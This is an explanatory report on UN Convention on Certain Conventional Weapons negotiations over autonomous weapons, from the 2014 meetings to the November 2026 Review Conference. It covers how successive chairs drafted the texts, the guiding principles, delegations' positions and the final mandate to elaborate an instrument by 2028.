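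Paragraph 37 of the final text kept the "must" on reviews. Hours before the adoption, Türkiye said that it read the word as restating only the duties each state already had, and that joining consensus did not mean accepting reviews as customary law (United Nations transcript, 4 September). On that reading, the paragraph adds no new duty for a state outside the Protocol.

The reported deletion of "predictable" and "reliable" also affects reviewers, who lose two common criteria for judging test results. Utrecht University had argued on 2 September that the draft covered much of what the two words meant elsewhere, for example in its ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate. Some of that substance remains. A week later, den Bosch presented the final report in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* and described a requirement that people be able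 to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

In another respect, the report may give reviewers more work. Sari notes in EJIL: Talk! that under the report's wider description of an autonomous weapon, a sensor that is not itself a weapon might need an Article 36 review merely because its data could feed a weapon. In a large network, the combination of components that identifies and strikes a target can change from day to day, so a reviewer could not list every version in advance. The chair maintained that the new wording meant the same as the old, and Sari finds it unclear whether states intended the wider reading.

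Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the November Review Conference produced no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. A defence ministry that reviews an autonomous weapon today therefore still does so under the Protocol or its own national rules.

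## What did the chairs do with the delegations' positions?

The chair of the talks has to turn the delegations' positions into a text that nobody will block. To do this, the chair proposes the timetable, asks questions, drafts and redrafts the text, sums up the discussion and meets delegations in private. The chair cannot outvote anyone, and the parties decide the mandate and the number of meeting days.

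Drafting gives the chair power because he can change a draft without everyone's agreement. In August 2024 the chair, Robert in den Bosch, described autonomous weapons in a way that covered systems needing only "nominal human input" after activation, so that a state could not escape the rules by having someone press a button. Some delegations thought the phrase belonged elsewhere in the text. He left it out of the version he circulated at the end of the session, although others disagreed, as he recorded in the United Nations' *Chair's summary* (2024). Several delegations had not seen that version before and were unsure where some of its language came from.

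The chair issued the summary "under his sole authority", so no delegation had to approve it. Chairs often write such summaries, which keep a proposal on record even if the agreed report omits it.

The chairs were diplomats, not military advisers, and relied on delegations and invited experts for military and technical knowledge.

| Years | Chair | Country | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel | France | Report on the first informal meeting |
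| 2015 and 2016 | Michael Biontino | Germany | Recommendation to set up the expert group |
| 2017 and 2018 | Amandeep Gill | India | Ten "possible guiding principles" |
| 2019 | Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski | North Macedonia | Eleven guiding principles |
| 2020 | Jānis Kārkliņš | Latvia | National commentaries on the principles |
| 2021 | Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve | Belgium | No agreement on a substantive report |
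| 2022 and 2023 | Flávio Soares Damico | Brazil | Two short agreed reports |
| 2024 to 2026 | Robert in den Bosch | Netherlands | Agreed elements of an instrument |

Gjorgjinski apparently stood in for Kārkliņš at the September 2020 session.

### Gill's questions and panels

Gill was India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's standing negotiating body in Geneva, and had trained as an engineer. He took over a new group that had no draft and no agreed definition of its subject. The parties cancelled the group's first session, due in August 2017, because some states had not paid their contributions, which left it less time than planned.

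That September he circulated a "food-for-thought" paper made up mostly of questions about technology, military effects, and law and ethics. One question was whether autonomous weapons could fit into existing military chains of command. A delegation could answer that without first saying whether it supported a treaty, and answering it well required someone who knew how a chain of command works.

When the group met in November, Gill arranged panels of outside experts on the same subjects. Delegations without a weapons scientist or a military lawyer could question the panellists. The panels also took up much of the five-day session, which left less time to discuss what a treaty might contain. The group still agreed that international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, that states remain responsible for using them in armed conflict, and that its work should not hamper civilian technology.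 All three points reappeared in the principles of 2018.

In 2018 Gill sorted the competing ways of describing an autonomous weapon into four approaches. Delegations could set aside irrelevant features, list relevant ones, focus on who remains accountable, or start from the effects they wanted to prevent. He didn't make the group choose one, or choose among the four possible outcomes set out in the report: a binding treaty, a political declaration, further work on how existing law applies, and no new measures.

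His most influential contribution was probably a diagram of the stages in a weapon's life at which people are involved. The stages are political direction before development, research and development, testing and certification, deployment and training, use (including the chance to abort), and assessment afterwards. For a loitering munition, for example, a minister approves the project, engineers choose the images that train its software, and testers measure its errors. A commander then sets the area and duration of a mission, an operator launches the munition or calls it off, and the unit studies the result.

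Both sides could accept the diagram because it included both the earlier decisions that some governments saw as adding up to control and a "use and abort" stage for those that wanted control during an attack. But it did not rank the stages, so a state could still argue that thorough testing justified less control at the time of attack. Much of the disagreement between the two sides was about that argument.

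In a 2019 essay on AI and international security in *Ethics & International Affairs*, Gill asked whether multilateral forums could bring companies as well as states into setting norms. He also expected civilian uses of AI to shape views on arms control, much as nuclear energy and the peaceful uses of space had influenced debates on nuclear weapons and missiles. This fits how he ran the talks, with technologists on the panels and a principle protecting peaceful uses. In 2022 the UN Secretary-General appointed him Envoy on Technology.

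### From ten principles to eleven

The group's August 2018 report listed ten "possible guiding principles". The word "possible" mattered because some governments wanted the list to lead to a treaty and others wanted it to replace one.

Gjorgjinski took up the list in 2019. That August the group added an eleventh principle, which became Guiding Principle C, and the Convention's parties endorsed the full set in November. Under Principle C, interaction between people and machines should ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. This interaction may take various forms and happen at various stages of a weapon's life, a provision that summarizes Gill's diagram. The amount needed depends on the operational context and the weapon's characteristics. The principle does not mention control or set a minimum level of interaction.

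The other ten cover the following ground:

- International humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons systems (A).
- People remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine (B), and the weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command and control (D).
- States must determine whether a new weapon would be lawful (E).
- They should consider safeguards against hacking, theft by terrorists and proliferation (F), and assess and reduce risks during design and testing (G).
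- They should consider how the technology could help them comply with the law (H).
- Policymakers should not speak of the weapons as if they were human (I) or hamper peaceful uses of the technology (J).
- The Convention is an appropriate place for the work because it seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian considerations (K).

Supporters of a ban thought the list of guiding principles was far too weak. In March 2019, when it still had ten entries, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the meeting that the principles on humanitarian law and weapons reviews simply restated the law. She said in *Statement on Guiding Principles, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* that others were points nobody disputed. She also objected that the list mentioned "potential policy measures" without containing any and left out a binding treaty even as a possible goal.

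Her complaint was about the agenda, which is central to a chair's power. Gjorgjinski had set aside that afternoon for the principles instead of the range of proposals for what to do next, and she feared that this would prejudice the debate. Her fear was reasonable, because the parties had given the group only seven days of meetings that year, and a government that opposed a treaty could discuss principles indefinitely.

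Docherty was right that most of the list changed nothing for a state that already obeyed the law. She also noticed that "responsibility" sometimes meant legal liability and sometimes human control. The eleventh principle partly addressed this by treating the human role separately, but left the amount of control undefined. The best argument for the list is that it lasted. States that disagreed about a treaty could no longer easily dispute that accountability stays with people, and the September 2026 report includes the same idea.

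The next chairs tried to build on the principles. Kārkliņš asked governments to explain how they would put them into practice. Pecsteen tried to turn their answers into recommendations but could not get consensus in 2021. Damico obtained a report in 2023 that included limits on targets, duration and area, but much else was cut. In a United Nations transcript of March 2026, a Pakistani delegate recalled sitting until one or two in the morning while delegates were asked whether they could live with each passage. He said they "ended up deleting almost everything". He overstated the losses, but several delegations wanted to avoid a repeat.

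### In den Bosch's text in boxes

In den Bosch had a three-year mandate to produce elements of an instrument. He too started by putting questions to delegations, in 2024. He circulated the answers and held online consultations in May and June, including a separate one for observers. In August he showed delegations a draft on screen. The United Nations summary records his condition that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", so a delegation could help to improve a paragraph without committing itself to the whole draft.

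The first version followed the two-tier approach of prohibiting some autonomous weapons and limiting the rest, which had broad support. It prohibited those that operate "without appropriate control or human judgement", and required a weapon's effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The 2026 drafts therefore restored the words "predictable" and "reliable".

Later versions divided the text into five boxes. Box I described the weapons, Box II applied existing law to them, and Box III dealt with human judgement and control. Box IV covered testing, legal reviews and similar measures, and Box V covered accountability. The boxes let the group work on one dispute without reopening the others. According to Reaching Critical Will's document list, revised versions of Boxes I and II came out on 5 March 2025, and a revised Box III came out the next day.

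The chair also wrote papers explaining the hardest concepts. His 2025 background paper covered context-appropriate human judgement and control, as well as a weapon's critical functions, which are those that find, select and engage a target. That September he revised Box I, added suggestions the next day, and wrote further thoughts on the critical functions the day after. Such papers let a chair explain what a phrase is supposed to mean without asking anyone to adopt the explanation.

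Delegations disagreed over the word "lethal". Some wanted to delete it because humanitarian law also protects people from injury. Others insisted on it, partly to keep defensive systems out of any prohibition. In 2024 the chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed a footnote explaining that the term covered weapons able to cause death, injury, destruction or damage. The group discussed the footnote at length but did not agree on it.

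By 2026 the chair was cutting back on discussion. Reaching Critical Will reports that he planned to open the March session without a general debate, take comments box by box and then concentrate on the disagreements. He also pressed publicly for speed. "We will be overtaken by technological developments," he told Reuters that month in an interview carried by ThePrint.

At the end of the March session, the chair told delegations that he had only one more chance at a complete revision and promised more private consultations. Russia asked for the draft report by early June because its ministries needed time to study it. The chair acknowledged that many capitals had the same difficulty, but he circulated the draft about a month later than Russia had asked.

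Delegations also disagreed about where to put the elements. Pakistan preferred an annex, as in 2019, and Austria leaned towards one too. Belgium wanted a format that would not require every state to endorse every word, to avoid a "deleting through consensus spree" (the United Nations transcript). Russia wanted the elements in the report's conclusions, where they ended up. An annex might not have saved the passages lost in September, since the group would still have had to adopt the report by consensus. A week later Austria regretted that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute", according to a United Nations transcript.

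The two chairs' methods suited different tasks. Gill looked for descriptions broad enough to cover every delegation's position, which produced agreement quickly but left the main dispute for later. In den Bosch put the dispute into sentences that a government could accept, amend or refuse. This gave defence ministries specific wording to check and opponents a chance to remove it. Even so, the resulting text was more detailed than the 2019 principles. It calls for limits on targets, duration and area, and for people to be able to stop a weapon where feasible. Gill could hardly have started with such a text in 2017, when states did not agree on what they were discussing.

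### The Review Conference of November 2026

In den Bosch used the report to ask the Seventh Review Conference to endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Julien Thöni of Switzerland presided over the conference, and Elmer Schialer of Peru chaired the committee on autonomous weapons. On 23 October Schialer proposed negotiating a draft protocol by 2028, and he and Thöni began closed consultations five days later (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

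Others had their own proposals. The table follows 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), which draws on the adopted final document and the working papers.

| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
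| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument, "without prejudging its nature" | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Support for a binding treaty was broad, though the published figures count different things. Stop Killer Robots (2026) found in August that over 70 states, 66 of them parties to the Convention, were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) gives the campaign's wider tally of 130 countries that support a binding instrument in general. Midway through the conference, the campaign counted 98 such states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

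In October, 163 countries had voted in a UN General Assembly committee to urge the Convention's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and nine countries, including China, abstained. But a country could vote for the resolution and still want something weaker than a treaty.

The United States set out its reasons in a working paper of 4 November. According to 日本時事新聞, it argued that a non-binding document would be easier to revise as technology and military practice changed, and that states could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. In 2023 it had relied more on timing. Breaking Defense (2023) quoted the State Department as saying it was "not the right time to begin negotiating",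 and reported a fear that a treaty would restrict only the countries that complied.

The point about speed has some merit. The Convention's ban on blinding lasers was adopted in 1995 and took nearly three years to enter into force. At that pace, a protocol adopted in late 2028 would bind its first members in 2031. The American document would be ready about two years earlier. However, governments could ignore it without breaking any new rule, and its flexibility would make it as easy to weaken as to improve. The ICRC addressed the need for new limits in its own working paper, replying that the expert group had only confirmed general principles. It noted that a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably had wide support but was not in the final text.

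At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia repeated its long-standing view that existing law is enough and that each state should choose its own form of human control. According to the United Nations transcript, it added that autonomous weapons could "significantly reduce" the harmful effects of using force. But if each state chooses its own form of control, governments have no common standard for judging each other's weapons.

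Russia blocked the conference's agenda on Monday, and the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. By Thursday evening the operative parts of Schialer's proposal were all in square brackets, which mark wording that is not agreed. According to Løvold, a "framework protocol" appeared on Friday afternoon, although nobody seemed sure what that was. It became first a plain "protocol" and then an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning the text still called for negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and both were removed before morning.

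The remaining instruction was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group is to set out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and which measures would help states comply, and to consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. It must also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. Schialer's 2028 deadline was kept, but his protocol and a third of his meeting days were dropped.

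The decision is a modest advance on the previous mandate, which covered only the elements of an instrument. The Swiss foreign ministry called it a "significant step forward" in a statement reproduced by Ziegler. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" but also of a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News. Campaigners were much less positive, and Løvold concluded that states serious about a treaty would have to pursue it elsewhere.

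The expert group's next session opens on 1 March 2027. A binding protocol would need consensus twice, first when the group agrees on its recommendation and again when the parties meet in 2028.
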